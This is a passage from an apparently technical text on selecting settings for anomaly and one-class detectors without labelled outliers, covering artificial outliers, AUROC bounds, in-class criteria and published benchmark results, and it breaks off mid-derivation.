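Perturbation is a simpler method that adds Gaussian noise to every measurement of every training point and treats the results as outliers. The builder increases the noise until a plain enclosing sphere rejects half of the noisy points. The idea is that a tightly fitted detector has many training points close to its boundary, so the noise will push many of them out, while a loose detector will still accept them.

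Many of the points made by adding noise to in-class examples still belong to the class. Suppose a single measurement follows a standard normal distribution for in-class inputs, and the added noise has the same spread. If both kinds of error count equally, the detector with the lowest estimated error accepts values between −1.18 and 1.18. It flags 24% of in-class inputs and accepts 60% of the noisy points. A builder who uses noisy points to choose a kernel width should therefore set the threshold separately, on a calibration set.

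Other generators break the relations between measurements. If a motor runs hot only under a heavy load, the generator can combine the temperature from one healthy reading with the load from another. Some combinations will describe a hot motor with almost no load, which is suspicious even though both values are common. This can't work if the measurements are independent within the class, because the recombined readings then have the same distribution as the real ones.

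Steinbuss and Böhm compared 11 generators on 16 benchmark datasets, with 20 repetitions. They scored detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. The table shows some of the averages.

| Artificial outliers | Mean MCC |
|---|---|
| Drawn from a separate Gaussian for each measurement | 0.47 |
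| Training points plus noise | 0.41 |
| Measurements recombined from different training points | 0.39 |
| Data shifting | 0.28 |
| Uniform in a box | 0.26 |
| Uniform in a sphere | 0.25 |
| More than three standard deviations from the mean in every measurement | 0.11 |

The points in the last row are so far out that almost any boundary excludes them, so they can't help in choosing one. The points at the top of the table overlap with the class. Data shifting did only slightly better than uniform sampling, although the uniform methods were at a disadvantage here because they used no more artificial outliers than there were training points.

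These averages combine tests on real outliers with tests on artificial ones, and Steinbuss and Böhm found that detectors scored clearly differently on the two. They also found that the best generator depended heavily on the dataset. The averages are a reason to try recombination or fitted Gaussians early, but neither is certain to suit a given machine.

### Edited photographs as a validation set

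Random points are of little use for photographs because random pixels look like static, which any detector will flag. In *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead edit real in-class photographs. One method, CutPaste, copies a random patch of a photograph onto another part of it. Another, style transfer, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a new picture with the content of one photograph and the style of another. Fung and colleagues used a generator already trained on ImageNet, without training it further. From 20 photographs of a black-footed albatross, for example, they made 100 albatross-like pictures with odd shapes or markings.

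Fung and colleagues mixed the edited pictures with untouched photographs and measured the AUROC of ten candidate detectors on the mixture. Each candidate scored an image by its distance to its three nearest in-class neighbours, and only the pretrained network that supplied the features differed. They selected the candidate with the highest AUROC, then checked each choice against real outliers in 329 tasks: 200 species of birds, 102 species of flowers, and 27 industrial products from two collections, MVTec-AD and VisA.

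The table gives the average AUROC on real outliers from the hardest class to detect, such as the most confusing other species or type of defect.

| Images | Always the largest network | Chosen with style transfer | Chosen with CutPaste | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.653 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.826 |
| Flowers | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Products, MVTec-AD | 0.716 | 0.670 | 0.678 | 0.785 |
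| Products, VisA | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.674 | 0.752 |

For birds, using either kind of edited picture to choose a candidate closed about half of the gap between the largest network and the best candidate. Style transfer identified the best candidate for 66 of the 200 species, where a random choice would identify it for 20. When all other species served as outliers, which is an easier task, style transfer identified the best candidate for 109.

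Artificial outliers worked much less well for the products in MVTec-AD. Choosing with CutPaste's edited pictures found the best candidate in 3 of the 27 cases, and a random choice would be expected to find it in 2.7. Ignoring the edited pictures and always taking the largest network would have found it in 5.

Fung and colleagues explain the difference by plotting the features of real and artificial outliers. Style transfer changes the whole bird, much as a change of species does. A product defect may be just one bent pin on a chip, which leaves the photograph close to the normal ones. CutPaste makes local changes that look more like such a defect, but the resemblance wasn't enough to make the selection reliable. Fung and colleagues also looked for a mathematical guarantee that artificial outliers would rank detectors in the right order, but found no useful one.

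The artificial outliers also have to be hard enough to detect. When Fung and colleagues used unrelated photographs from Tiny-ImageNet instead, most candidates scored an AUROC of about 1, so the scores were almost useless for choosing between them.

The same approach can choose the wording for CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. A builder can detect outliers by checking whether a picture matches "a photo of a transistor" better than "a photo of a transistor with defect", but small changes in wording affect the results. On the hardest outliers for each flower, using style transfer to choose among ten wordings raised the average AUROC from 0.697 for the default wording to 0.729. The best wording for each task would have given 0.759.

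### Tuning through a bound on AUROC

Trying every candidate becomes impractical when a detector has hundreds of adjustable weights. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Anomaly-Free Self-Optimization via AUC Bounds*, tune such weights for detectors of faulty machine sounds. AUROC itself is awkward to optimize because it counts correctly ordered pairs, and a tiny change in a weight usually changes no pair's order. They use a smooth lower bound instead:

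$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{1}{B}, \qquad B = 1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}[z_\text{in}] + \operatorname{Var}[z_\text{out}]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[z_\text{out}] - \mathbb{E}[z_\text{in}]\big)^2},$$

where $z_\text{in}$ and $z_\text{out}$ are the scores of in-class inputs and outliers. A lower $B$ means a higher guaranteed AUROC.

The bound follows from Cantelli's inequality. Let $D$ be the score of a random outlier minus that of a random in-class input, and let $\Delta > 0$ and $V$ be the mean and variance of $D$. AUROC is the probability that $D$ is positive. By the inequality, $D$ is zero or less with probability at most $V/(V+\Delta^2)$, so AUROC is at least $\Delta^2/(V+\Delta^2)$, which equals $1/B$.

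The bound can be very loose. If both sets of scores are normal with unit variance and their means are 3 apart, the bound is 0.82 and the true AUROC is 0.98. With means 1.5 apart, the bound is 0.53 and the true AUROC is 0.86. The bound still ranks these two cases correctly, and tuning mostly needs a correct ranking. The more serious limitation is that a builder has to compute $z_\text{out}$ from artificial outliers, so the guarantee covers only those outliers.

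Wilkinghoff and Tan combine four pretrained audio models with 52 ways of summarizing a clip to make 208 detectors. Each detector turns a clip into a list of numbers and scores the clip by its distance to the nearest healthy clip. They make artificial outliers by taking each number in the list from a different healthy clip, as with the motor's temperature and load. They then average the 208 scores, starting with equal weights and adjusting them in 100 small steps to lower $B$.

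They tested this on DCASE data from 2022 to 2025. The table gives the official DCASE score, a percentage that combines AUROC and partial AUROC. "Local scaling" adjusts each distance for how closely spaced the healthy clips are in that area.

| Choice of detector | Plain distance | Local scaling | Local scaling with variance correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random single detector | 58.9 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
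| Single detector chosen with labelled faults | 61.7 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| Equal average of all 208 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| Average tuned through the bound | 61.1 | 64.4 | 64.9 |

With local scaling, tuning without any faults beat a choice made with labelled faults by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.6). But the tuned result is an average of 208 detectors, while the labelled choice is a single detector. An equal average, which uses no outliers, matched the labelled choice, and tuning added 0.8 points. With plain distances, the tuned average was slightly behind the labelled choice, though the difference was within the margin of error. An oracle that used the labels more freely to pick a single detector scored 65.5, 68.4 and 68.8, so there was considerable room for improvement in every column.

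The method also has an adjustable factor, $\alpha$, that multiplies the scores of the artificial outliers during tuning. Wilkinghoff and Tan added it because different detectors can put these scores on very different scales. But when all scores are positive and the artificial outliers score higher on average, raising $\alpha$ always lowers $B$, which approaches $1 + \operatorname{Var}[z_\text{out}]/\mathbb{E}[z_\text{out}]^2$. In that limit, the objective no longer depends on the in-class scores. A run of 100 steps ends well before that limit, and learning $\alpha$ raised the results with recombined outliers by 0.3 to 0.7 points. A much longer run might not bring the same benefit.

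The bound comes from a companion paper, *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026), which uses it to pick one of the 208 detectors. The variance of the in-class scores alone was not enough to compare detectors built on different audio models, and adding artificial outliers improved the choice substantially. The paper recommends recombined outliers as a practical default because they need only the healthy clips. A more varied set gave the lowest losses, but it included healthy sounds from other kinds of machines, which a factory with a single machine wouldn't have.

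### Training on artificial outliers

A builder can train an ordinary two-class classifier to separate artificial outliers from the in-class data, instead of using the outliers to tune a one-class model. Steinwart and colleagues did this with a support vector machine and uniformly distributed artificial outliers. In Steinbuss and Böhm's experiments, the two approaches performed almost the same, with a mean MCC of 0.31 for a tuned two-class classifier and 0.30 for a tuned one-class SVM.

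*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou et al., 2025) applies the idea to cases where the people building a detector have examples of one kind of outlier and worry about others. Suppose a clinic has blood pressure readings from healthy people and from patients with hypertension. A classifier trained on these two groups will learn to flag high readings. But it may accept a dangerously low one, because low readings are even rarer among the known patients than among healthy people.

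The classifier compares the density of healthy readings with that of the outlier class. Suppose that at some low pressure the density of healthy readings is 0.001 and that of the known patients is 0.000001, both relative to a uniform distribution over all possible readings. The healthy density is 1,000 times higher, so the classifier accepts the reading. If half of the outlier class instead consists of uniform random readings, its density rises to about 0.5, which is 500 times the healthy density, and the classifier flags the reading. With no known outliers, the approach reduces to Steinwart and colleagues' method.

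Lau and colleagues also prove that the error of such a neural network approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow, but the guaranteed rate is slow when the data have many dimensions. Under moderate smoothness and noise assumptions (both exponents in their theorem equal to one), and ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the bound on the gap between the two errors takes about 90 times as much data in ten dimensions. With the 384 numbers they use to represent a text, it takes about $10^{58}$ times as much. The lowest possible error is again measured against a mixture of known outliers and uniform points, not against future outliers.

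In experiments on network traffic, medical records, product photographs and text, adding uniformly distributed artificial points improved detection for 19 of 24 kinds of outlier that were absent from training. In the network traffic experiment, the only kind of outlier in the training data was privilege escalation, an attack in which an intruder gains extra permissions. The number of artificial points affected the detector's score, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve. This area averages precision, the share of alarms that are real outliers, over different detection rates.

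| Artificial outliers per real training example | Denial of service | Probing | Remote access | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

One artificial outlier per thousand real examples brought most of the benefit. Without any, the classifier did worse on denial-of-service attacks and probes than random scores, which would give 0.43 and 0.20. Adding artificial outliers also weakened the classifier's response to the known attack, and that response kept falling as more of these random points diluted the real examples.

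A few random points can help in training, although Tax and Duin needed 100,000 to estimate volume and still failed in high dimensions, probably because the points are used differently. When estimating volume, a point is informative only if it lands in or near the accepted region. In training, a point far from the data also pushes the network to flag the space around it, and the network extends this to places where no point fell. Photographs, with 1,024 numbers each, had the most improvements.

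The benefit depends on the model, however. Two of the five methods that Lau and colleagues tested build on autoencoders. One improved on 18 of the 24 unknown kinds, but 14 of those 18 were in the photographs. The other improved on only nine. Results on text were also mixed.

### How the methods compare with tuning on real outliers

A 2023 study compared three of these methods (data shifting, perturbation and uniform points in a sphere) with tuning on labelled outliers. It tested 14 algorithms, including SVDD, Gaussian mixtures, nearest neighbours, autoencoders and Deep SVDD, on data from 50 sources, most of them ordinary classification datasets such as measurements of wines or irises. The researchers made 200 tasks by treating one class as in-class data and the others as outliers. For another 157 they swapped the roles, so the in-class data usually had several clusters.

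For each task, they set aside 20% of the data for testing and repeated the experiment 30 times with different splits. For the labelled method, they tried each algorithm's settings, such as 25 kernel widths, and kept those with the highest AUROC in ten-fold cross-validation. The other three methods could not use any outliers from the training data. Uniform sampling used 100,000 points, the same number Tax and Duin used, and perturbation used ten noisy copies of each dataset.

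Data shifting was usually the best of the three and uniform sampling usually the worst, whether the tasks had one cluster or several, and few dimensions or many. When tuned with labelled outliers on tasks with a single in-class cluster, the three best algorithms by average AUROC were Gaussian mixtures (0.87), SVDD (0.85) and a boundary method based on linear programming (0.83). All three stayed in the top group when tuned with data shifting. With perturbation or uniform sampling, SVDD and the linear programming method fell to near the bottom, even though Tax and Duin designed uniform sampling for SVDD.

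These rankings changed completely when the researchers used each algorithm's own threshold and measured the MCC. SVDD and the linear programming method were the two worst of the 14, even with labelled outliers. Nearest-neighbour methods had the highest averages, at 0.47 to 0.49. SVDD ranked outliers above in-class inputs but set its threshold in the wrong place. The tuning didn't penalise this, because AUROC ignores the threshold. Calibrating SVDD's scores on held-out data avoids most of the problem.

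The researchers also combined all 14 algorithms by averaging a function of their ranks. The combination performed about as well as SVDD and Gaussian mixtures but had fewer bad failures, with an AUROC below 0.7 on three datasets, compared with six for the two single models. Using labelled outliers to select only the better-than-average algorithms raised the combination's mean AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89. Combinations chosen with artificial outliers were also consistently among the top performers.

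The researchers conclude that builders can select models effectively without outliers, mainly because the same algorithms performed best with and without labels. This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it seems, because the ranking would also have stayed the same if the lack of labels had made every algorithm worse by the same amount. A builder who has already chosen an algorithm needs to know how much detection performance it loses without labels, and a ranking doesn't show this.

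The choice of tasks also favoured the methods. The outliers for one species of iris were other irises, which probably lie around the class, often close to its edge, where data shifting puts its points. The researchers also dropped every task on which no algorithm reached an AUROC of 0.5. This removes cases like the short straws, where the outliers sit in the middle of the class and every method in this section would mislead the builder. A builder without labelled outliers can't drop such cases because they can't recognize them.

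Steinbuss and Böhm's results add to the doubt, since data shifting only slightly outperformed uniform sampling on their datasets. They used different data, different classifiers and fewer uniform points, so the two comparisons don't contradict each other. But someone building a detector can't tell from in-class data which comparison a new problem will resemble.

A better generator cannot remove this uncertainty by itself. In the two-factory example, data shifting, perturbation and recombination would produce the same artificial faults for both factories and lead to the same choice of detector, although each factory needs a different one. An engineer who has heard a worn bearing squeal can do better by adding squeals to the healthy recordings, but this relies on the engineer's experience of real faults.

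## Choosing settings by defaults, stability and other in-class criteria

A builder can also choose hyperparameters without generating outliers, either by copying settings that worked on other data or by computing a criterion from the in-class data and the candidates' scores. The two-factory argument still applies, so each of these methods favours some kinds of outlier over others. The assumption about which outliers will appear is often harder to spot than with artificial outliers, because there are no generated points to look at.

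### Defaults carried over from other datasets

In *Average Localised Proximity*, Lenz, Peralta and Cornelis (2021) searched for the settings with the highest mean AUROC across 246 problems. They made the problems from 50 datasets in a public collection, each with one class as the in-class data and the remaining classes as outliers. Before the search, they rescaled each feature by the interquartile range of its in-class values.

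To test how well such defaults transfer, they left out one dataset at a time and used the settings that did best on the other 49. The table gives the recommended defaults and the mean AUROC on the left-out datasets, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the number of measurements.

| Algorithm | Default | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average localised proximity | $5.5 \ln n$ neighbours, compared with $6 \ln n$ others | 0.817 |
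| One-class SVM, Gaussian kernel | $\nu = 0.20$, width $s = 0.5\sqrt{m}$ | 0.814 |
| Mahalanobis distance | None needed | 0.806 |
| Nearest neighbour | $k = 1$ | 0.805 |
| Local outlier factor | $k = 2.5 \ln n$ | 0.803 |
| Isolation forest | Its inventors' own (100 trees) | 0.800 |

Local outlier factor compares how sparse the data are around an input with how sparse they are around its neighbours. Average localised proximity, which Lenz and colleagues invented, is a simpler version of the same idea. An isolation forest splits the data at random and gives a high score to inputs that end up alone after few splits.

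The SVM default of $\nu = 0.20$ lets the model leave up to a fifth of its training data outside the boundary, which would be too high a false-alarm rate for most factories. The search maximised AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, so it did not penalise this. Anyone who copies the setting should calibrate the threshold separately.

These defaults were chosen using labelled outliers from other people's datasets. A builder who uses them assumes that new outliers will differ from the class roughly as one species or type of wine differs from another. Even within the collection, the defaults don't always work well. With every dataset weighted equally, the median AUROC across the study's nine algorithms was above 0.9 on 44% of the problems, but below 0.5, or worse than chance, on another 10%.

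### The most complex model that is still consistent

Tax and Müller (2004), in *A Consistency-Based Model Selection for One-Class Classification*, proposed a rule that needs only in-class data. The builder makes the model more and more complex until it becomes inconsistent, meaning that it rejects clearly more held-out in-class examples than it should, and keeps the last consistent model.

"Clearly more" needs a number. *Online Learning with Regularized Kernel for One-class Classification* (2017) gives the limit as the target rate plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and *On The Construction of Extreme Learning Machine for Online and Offline One-Class* (2017) uses a multiple of two. With $\alpha$ for the target false-alarm rate and $M$ for the number of examples in each validation fold,

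$$\text{limit} = \alpha + 2\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{M}}.$$

Suppose a builder has 1,000 healthy clips, uses ten-fold cross-validation and wants to reject 5%. Each fold has 100 clips, so the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points and the limit is 9.4%. The builder then tries a one-class SVM with narrower and narrower kernels and gets these (invented) results:

| Kernel width | Held-out clips rejected | Consistent? |
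|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.1% | Yes |
| 6 | 5.6% | Yes |
| 3 | 7.8% | Yes |
| 1.5 | 16% | No |

The rule selects a width of 3. Picking the model with the fewest false alarms would have given a width of 12, the loosest boundary in the table. The chosen model rejects 7.8% of the clips instead of 5%, so it too needs a new threshold.

The rule also follows the minimum-volume principle, since a narrower kernel usually encloses less space. Unlike the method of counting random points in a sphere, it doesn't estimate the volume, so it doesn't break down in many dimensions. But it still fails on outliers in the middle of the class, like the short straws in Tax and Duin's textures.

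It also needs the candidates to be ordered by tightness. This is easy when only the kernel width varies, but with two settings there may be no single most complex model. For autoencoders, the usual order of complexity is the reverse of the order of tightness, because a larger middle layer makes the network more complex but lets it reconstruct a wider range of inputs.

The limit is also looser for smaller datasets, rising to 14.7% with 200 clips and falling to 6.4% with 10,000. The rule therefore allows the most complex models on the smallest datasets, which are least able to support them. Tax and Müller report that their experiments indicated the rule was useful, but this doesn't show how well it would work on a particular machine.

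### Held-out likelihood and reconstruction error

Likelihood and reconstruction error both measure how well a model fits in-class data it hasn't seen. Likelihood is safer because a probability density must integrate to one over the whole space, so a model that gives high density to some inputs must give low density to others. Reconstruction error has no such constraint, and a network can have low error on every input.

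The five training points from the earlier kernel example (four corners of a square and one point far away) show the effect of the budget. Fitting a kernel density to four of the points, computing the log density at the fifth, and averaging over the five choices of held-out point gives −10.2 at a width of 1, −5.2 at a width of 2 and −6.2 at a width of 12. The narrowest kernel scores worse than the middle one because it gives almost no density to a held-out point, and the widest does because it spreads its density over empty space. The middle width, which has the highest likelihood of the three, was also the sensible choice for the one-class SVM at $\nu = 0.2$.

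Held-out likelihood is therefore a reasonable way to set the width of a kernel density, but the earlier Glow experiment and million-input example showed that it is a much less reliable measure of detection. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues) mentions a well-known case in which generative models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Many detectors, including the one-class SVM, also don't produce a density.

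Choosing settings by reconstruction error can seriously harm detection. In *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection of Electric Vehicle Interior*, Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of 28 shapes on 400 synthesised recordings of the sound inside a healthy electric car, then tested them on five kinds of fault, such as whining and wind noise.

| Choice of network | AUROC, all faults | Whine | Wind noise |
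|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error on held-out healthy sound | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Average over all networks | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Best network, chosen with labelled faults | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Choosing by reconstruction error was much worse than choosing at random. The network with the lowest error had one layer of compression and 32 filters, the most of any candidate. That layer turns every block of four pixels in the spectrogram into one position with 32 numbers, so the network hardly has to compress anything and can reproduce faulty sounds as accurately as healthy ones. The network that detected faults best had six layers of compression and eight filters. Across the candidates, validation error and AUROC had a correlation of 0.60, so networks that were worse at reconstructing healthy sound tended to be better at finding faults.

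A high reconstruction error isn't a good target either, since a network that reconstructs nothing is also useless. Detection depends on the difference between the errors on healthy and faulty sound, and healthy recordings alone can't measure that difference. Kunte and colleagues got the best network by adding artificial faults to the validation set.

### Mass-volume and excess-mass curves

Another approach measures directly how tightly a score encloses the data. Goix proposed two such measures in 2016, and Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, explain and test them. The mass-volume curve gives the smallest volume a detector must accept in order to accept a share $a$ of the data. The excess-mass curve charges a price $t$ for each unit of volume and gives the best balance the detector can reach. For a detector that accepts inputs with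 scores up to $\phi$,

$$MV(a) = \min_{\phi}\,\{\text{volume accepted} : \text{share of data accepted} \ge a\},$$

$$EM(t) = \max_{\phi}\,\{\text{share of data accepted} - t \times \text{volume accepted}\}.$$

A good detector has a low mass-volume curve and a high excess-mass curve. For example, suppose in-class data follow a standard normal distribution, on a line from −10 to 10. One detector gives higher scores to numbers closer to zero, and another gives higher scores to lower numbers. To accept 95% of the data, the first needs an interval of length 3.9 and the second needs one of length 11.6. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit of length, their excess masses are 0.75 and 0.38. The first detector is better by both measures. Goix compares mass-volume curves only where detectors accept between 90% and 99.9% of the data, to limit the comparison to false-alarm rates that somebody might use.

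Both curves express the minimum-volume principle as a number, so they have the same problems. They assume that outliers are uniformly distributed, they can change with the choice of coordinates, and the volume is hard to estimate in many dimensions.

Ma and colleagues avoid the last problem by using the length of the range of accepted *scores* instead of the volume of accepted inputs, but this seems to create a worse problem. Dividing all of a detector's scores by ten changes none of its decisions, yet it makes the measured volume ten times smaller. Unless the scores are first put on a common scale, the measure partly favors detectors with small scores. The poor results they report for these curves may be due as much to this measure as to the curves themselves.

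### Agreement among the candidates

Agreement methods compare the candidate detectors with each other, whereas the methods so far judge each one alone. The theory is that good detectors give outputs close to the truth, and therefore close to each other, while bad detectors make different errors. Model centrality, one such method, measures how similar each candidate's ranking of the inputs is to every other candidate's and selects the candidate with the highest average similarity.

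Choosing a detector by its agreement with others can fail because bad detectors can also agree. If a builder's pool contains six detectors that respond to low-pitched sound and four that respond to high-pitched sound, a low-pitch detector will probably be chosen in both factories, although it misses nearly all the squealing bearings in the first. Adding near-copies of a detector to the pool makes it look better without adding any information about faults.

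Ma and colleagues ran the largest early test of these ideas. They trained 297 models, from eight algorithms with different settings, on 39 datasets, and used seven families of criteria to select one model for each dataset. Three had been made for this purpose: mass-volume and excess-mass curves, a measure of how easily a classifier can separate the highest-scoring points from the rest, and measures of how cleanly the scores fall into two clusters. None of these three was significantly better than picking a model at random. The other four, all agreement methods, were significantly better than random, but no better than an isolation forest, which takes a tiny fraction of the effort. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the seven would be useful in practice.

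Their datasets were unlabelled mixtures that already contained the outliers to be found. This should have made the task easier for criteria that reward a clean split of the scores into two clusters, one for inliers and one for outliers. When the data is clean and in-class, such a criterion may reward a model for splitting the class itself.

*AutoUAD* (Dai and Fan, 2025) tested several criteria in a setting closer to one-class detection, with 38 datasets and models trained only on normal examples. Choosing at random from a pool of up to 2,667 models gave a mean AUROC of 0.752, and a default isolation forest gave 0.781. Model centrality reached only 0.707 and a second agreement method 0.734, so agreement did worse than random choice here, although it did better in the other study. Dai and Fan attribute the poor result to the pool, because if most of its models are poor, the most typical one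 is poor too.

### Tuning deep detectors with AutoUAD

Dai and Fan aimed to tune detectors with many settings, including neural networks, using a search algorithm that tries settings one after another, guided by whichever criterion the builder supplies. They propose three criteria. The simplest uses only the scores of the training data. It subtracts the median score from the mean of the highest 5% and divides the result by the median, on the assumption that a good model gives low scores to most examples and much higher scores to a few unusual ones. This criterion is easy to inflate without improving the detector. For example, cubing every score can make it several times larger while leaving the ranking unchanged.

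Their best criterion, the normalized pseudo discrepancy (NPD), compares the scores of held-out in-class data with those of generated points:

$$\text{NPD} = \frac{\big(\operatorname{mean}(s_\text{gen}) - \operatorname{mean}(s_\text{val})\big)^2}{2\,\big(\operatorname{Var}(s_\text{gen}) + \operatorname{Var}(s_\text{val})\big)}.$$

The generated points come from a Gaussian that matches the training data's mean and variance in every measurement but has no correlations between measurements. Dai and Fan call the criterion "semi-internal", but these points are artificial outliers, of the type that performed best in Steinbuss and Böhm's comparison. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, NPD equals $1/(2(B-1))$, where $B$ is the quantity in Wilkinghoff and Tan's bound on AUROC, so raising NPD is the same as lowering $B$. One difference is that the square in NPD removes the sign,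 so a detector that gives the generated points *lower* scores than the in-class data can also get a high value.

The table shows the mean AUROC on real outliers. DPAD is a more recent neural method.

| Choice of settings | One-class SVM | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD | DPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.747 | 0.819 | 0.745 | 0.712 |
| Default | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.737 |
| Mass-volume and excess-mass | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.744 | 0.726 |
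| Training scores only (top 5% against median) | 0.765 | 0.822 | 0.736 | 0.740 |
| NPD | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.744 | 0.804 |
| Best, chosen with labelled outliers | 0.858 | 0.849 | 0.802 | 0.834 |

NPD closed most of the gap between random and best settings for the one-class SVM and DPAD. It didn't help Deep SVDD, and neither did the other criteria in the table. The criteria that actually used no outliers mostly performed close to random or default settings. Mass-volume curves did significantly worse than random for the SVM and significantly better for the autoencoder, so they are hard to recommend for either.

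Like recombined outliers, NPD works only if the in-class measurements have correlations that outliers can break. If the measurements are Gaussian and uncorrelated, NPD is close to zero for every model. Dai and Fan reply that detection is then easy because the builder knows the distribution. That is true for outliers far from the mean, but such a detector would miss the points on the diagonal line in Zhang and colleagues' example.

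### Published results that used labelled outliers

Many published detectors were tuned with real outliers, so their results are a poor guide to what someone without outliers can expect. Some researchers disclose this. In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) first train a network on in-class images with a made-up task, such as predicting an image's rotation, and then fit a one-class SVM or a kernel density to the network's features. They chose the learning rate, the batch size and other settings with 500 in-class images and 500 outliers from CIFAR-10. They admit that this may violate the one-class assumption, but call supervised model selection "inevitable" for deep models.

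In one version of the network, the final outputs separated outliers only slightly better than chance when the batches were large, and a batch size of 32 worked best. The one-class task gave no reason to choose 32, and the standard advice for the same training method in ordinary classification is to use large batches.

Sohn and colleagues then kept the same settings for all their other datasets. Their AUROC of 0.925 on CIFAR-10 therefore benefits from tuning on outliers from the same collection, but they reached 0.948 on pictures of clothing and 0.896 on cats and dogs without retuning. Those two results are more relevant to someone who has no outliers to tune on.

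ODIN, a detector for image classifiers, relied more heavily on outliers. It changes each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident, then flags the image if confidence is still low. This works because confidence tends to rise more for in-class images than for outliers. ODIN's inventors chose the size of the change from 21 values, separately for each outlier dataset, using an equal mix of in-class images and outliers from that dataset.

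Hsu and colleagues replaced this step with one that needs only in-class images. They tried six sizes and chose the one that most increased average confidence on held-out in-class images. They also changed a Mahalanobis detector that had used outliers to weight the network's layers, giving all layers equal weight instead. The table shows detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| In-class images | Outliers | ODIN, tuned on outliers | ODIN, in-class only | Mahalanobis, tuned on outliers | Mahalanobis, in-class only |
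|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 92% | 52% | 95% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 96% | 59% | 97% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 86% | 49% | 91% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 43% | 59% | 87% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 41% | 64% | 91% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71% | 35% | 83% | 43% |

ODIN's detection rate fell by roughly 35 to 40 percentage points in four of the six rows when it was tuned without outliers. It rose in the other two, which tuning can't explain. Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned results from an earlier paper, so some of each difference probably comes from using different networks. Even so, ODIN's 92% would have been a badly misleading forecast of its detection rate on unknown outliers.

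Hsu and colleagues also redesigned the classifier, and the new version, tuned without any outliers, caught 77 to 98% of the outliers in these six tests. In a harder test, with photographs of 173 kinds of object as in-class data and 172 other kinds as outliers, its AUROC was 0.698, against 0.751 for the baseline of using an ordinary classifier's confidence. The in-class version of ODIN scored 0.699 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.536. The methods that looked best on the standard outliers were worse than the baseline here, and in-class tuning did not reveal this.

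### What real outliers add

A builder without outliers gives up the gains from tuning on them. Lenz, Peralta and Cornelis (2021) measured those gains in *Optimised one-class classification performance*. They reused their 246 problems and tuned five algorithms on labelled outliers, trying up to 50 combinations of settings for each. Tuned settings became significantly better than the defaults after only two to four tries. Performance then mostly levelled off, although the one-class SVM kept improving for much longer.

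Tuning didn't help on every problem, and it could hurt on small datasets. For the nearest-neighbour detector, the best $k$ was 1, the default, in 39% of cases. The choice of algorithm could also matter more than tuning. A localised version of the nearest-neighbour detector was still worse after 50 tuning attempts than average localised proximity with its default settings. So using a robust algorithm with its defaults may work better than tuning a fragile one with real outliers.

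Even with labelled outliers, tuning slightly overestimates a detector's performance. The AUROC maximised during tuning was between 0.007 and 0.036 higher than the AUROC on new test data, depending on the algorithm. The test outliers also came from the same classes as the tuning outliers, and a factory's future faults may not resemble those.

The benchmarks behind these averages may also be of limited value. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a deliberately crude rule on ADBench, a widely used collection of datasets. The rule scores each input by the share of its measurements that fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. It came second out of five methods by average rank, slightly ahead of Deep SVDD, the one-class SVM and a more recent neural method, though the differences weren't statistically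 significant. Yet the rule can't detect an outlier in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the outlier's measurements is ordinary on its own.

If counting extreme values does this well, many benchmark outliers must have extreme values, and the settings that score best on such a benchmark may just be good at finding those values. This weakens the case for universal defaults and helps explain why volume-based criteria can perform reasonably well on average but fail on a particular dataset.

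Röchner and colleagues think existing methods of model selection offer limited benefit. They would rather group applications by properties such as the type of anomaly, the type of data and the time available, and carry settings over only within a group. One of their examples is local outlier factor, which ranks low overall on ADBench but beats the other algorithms on anomalies that are unusual only compared with their neighbours. The DCASE contest already allows something similar, since entrants can tune on recordings of faults in seven types of machine before being tested on five new types. Faults in one type of machine provide at least some evidence about faults in another, and probably better evidence than anomalies from unrelated data.

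## Estimating precision from unlabelled inputs and a few known outliers

A detector in use receives real, unlabelled outliers along with in-class inputs, and the outliers it flags add to the number of alarms. A builder who knows the false-alarm rate can use the number of alarms to recover some of the information that in-class data can't provide.

### A floor under alarm precision

Let $q$ be the share of incoming inputs that the detector flags. With $\pi$, $d$ and $f$ for the base rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate as before, $q = \pi d + (1-\pi) f$, and therefore

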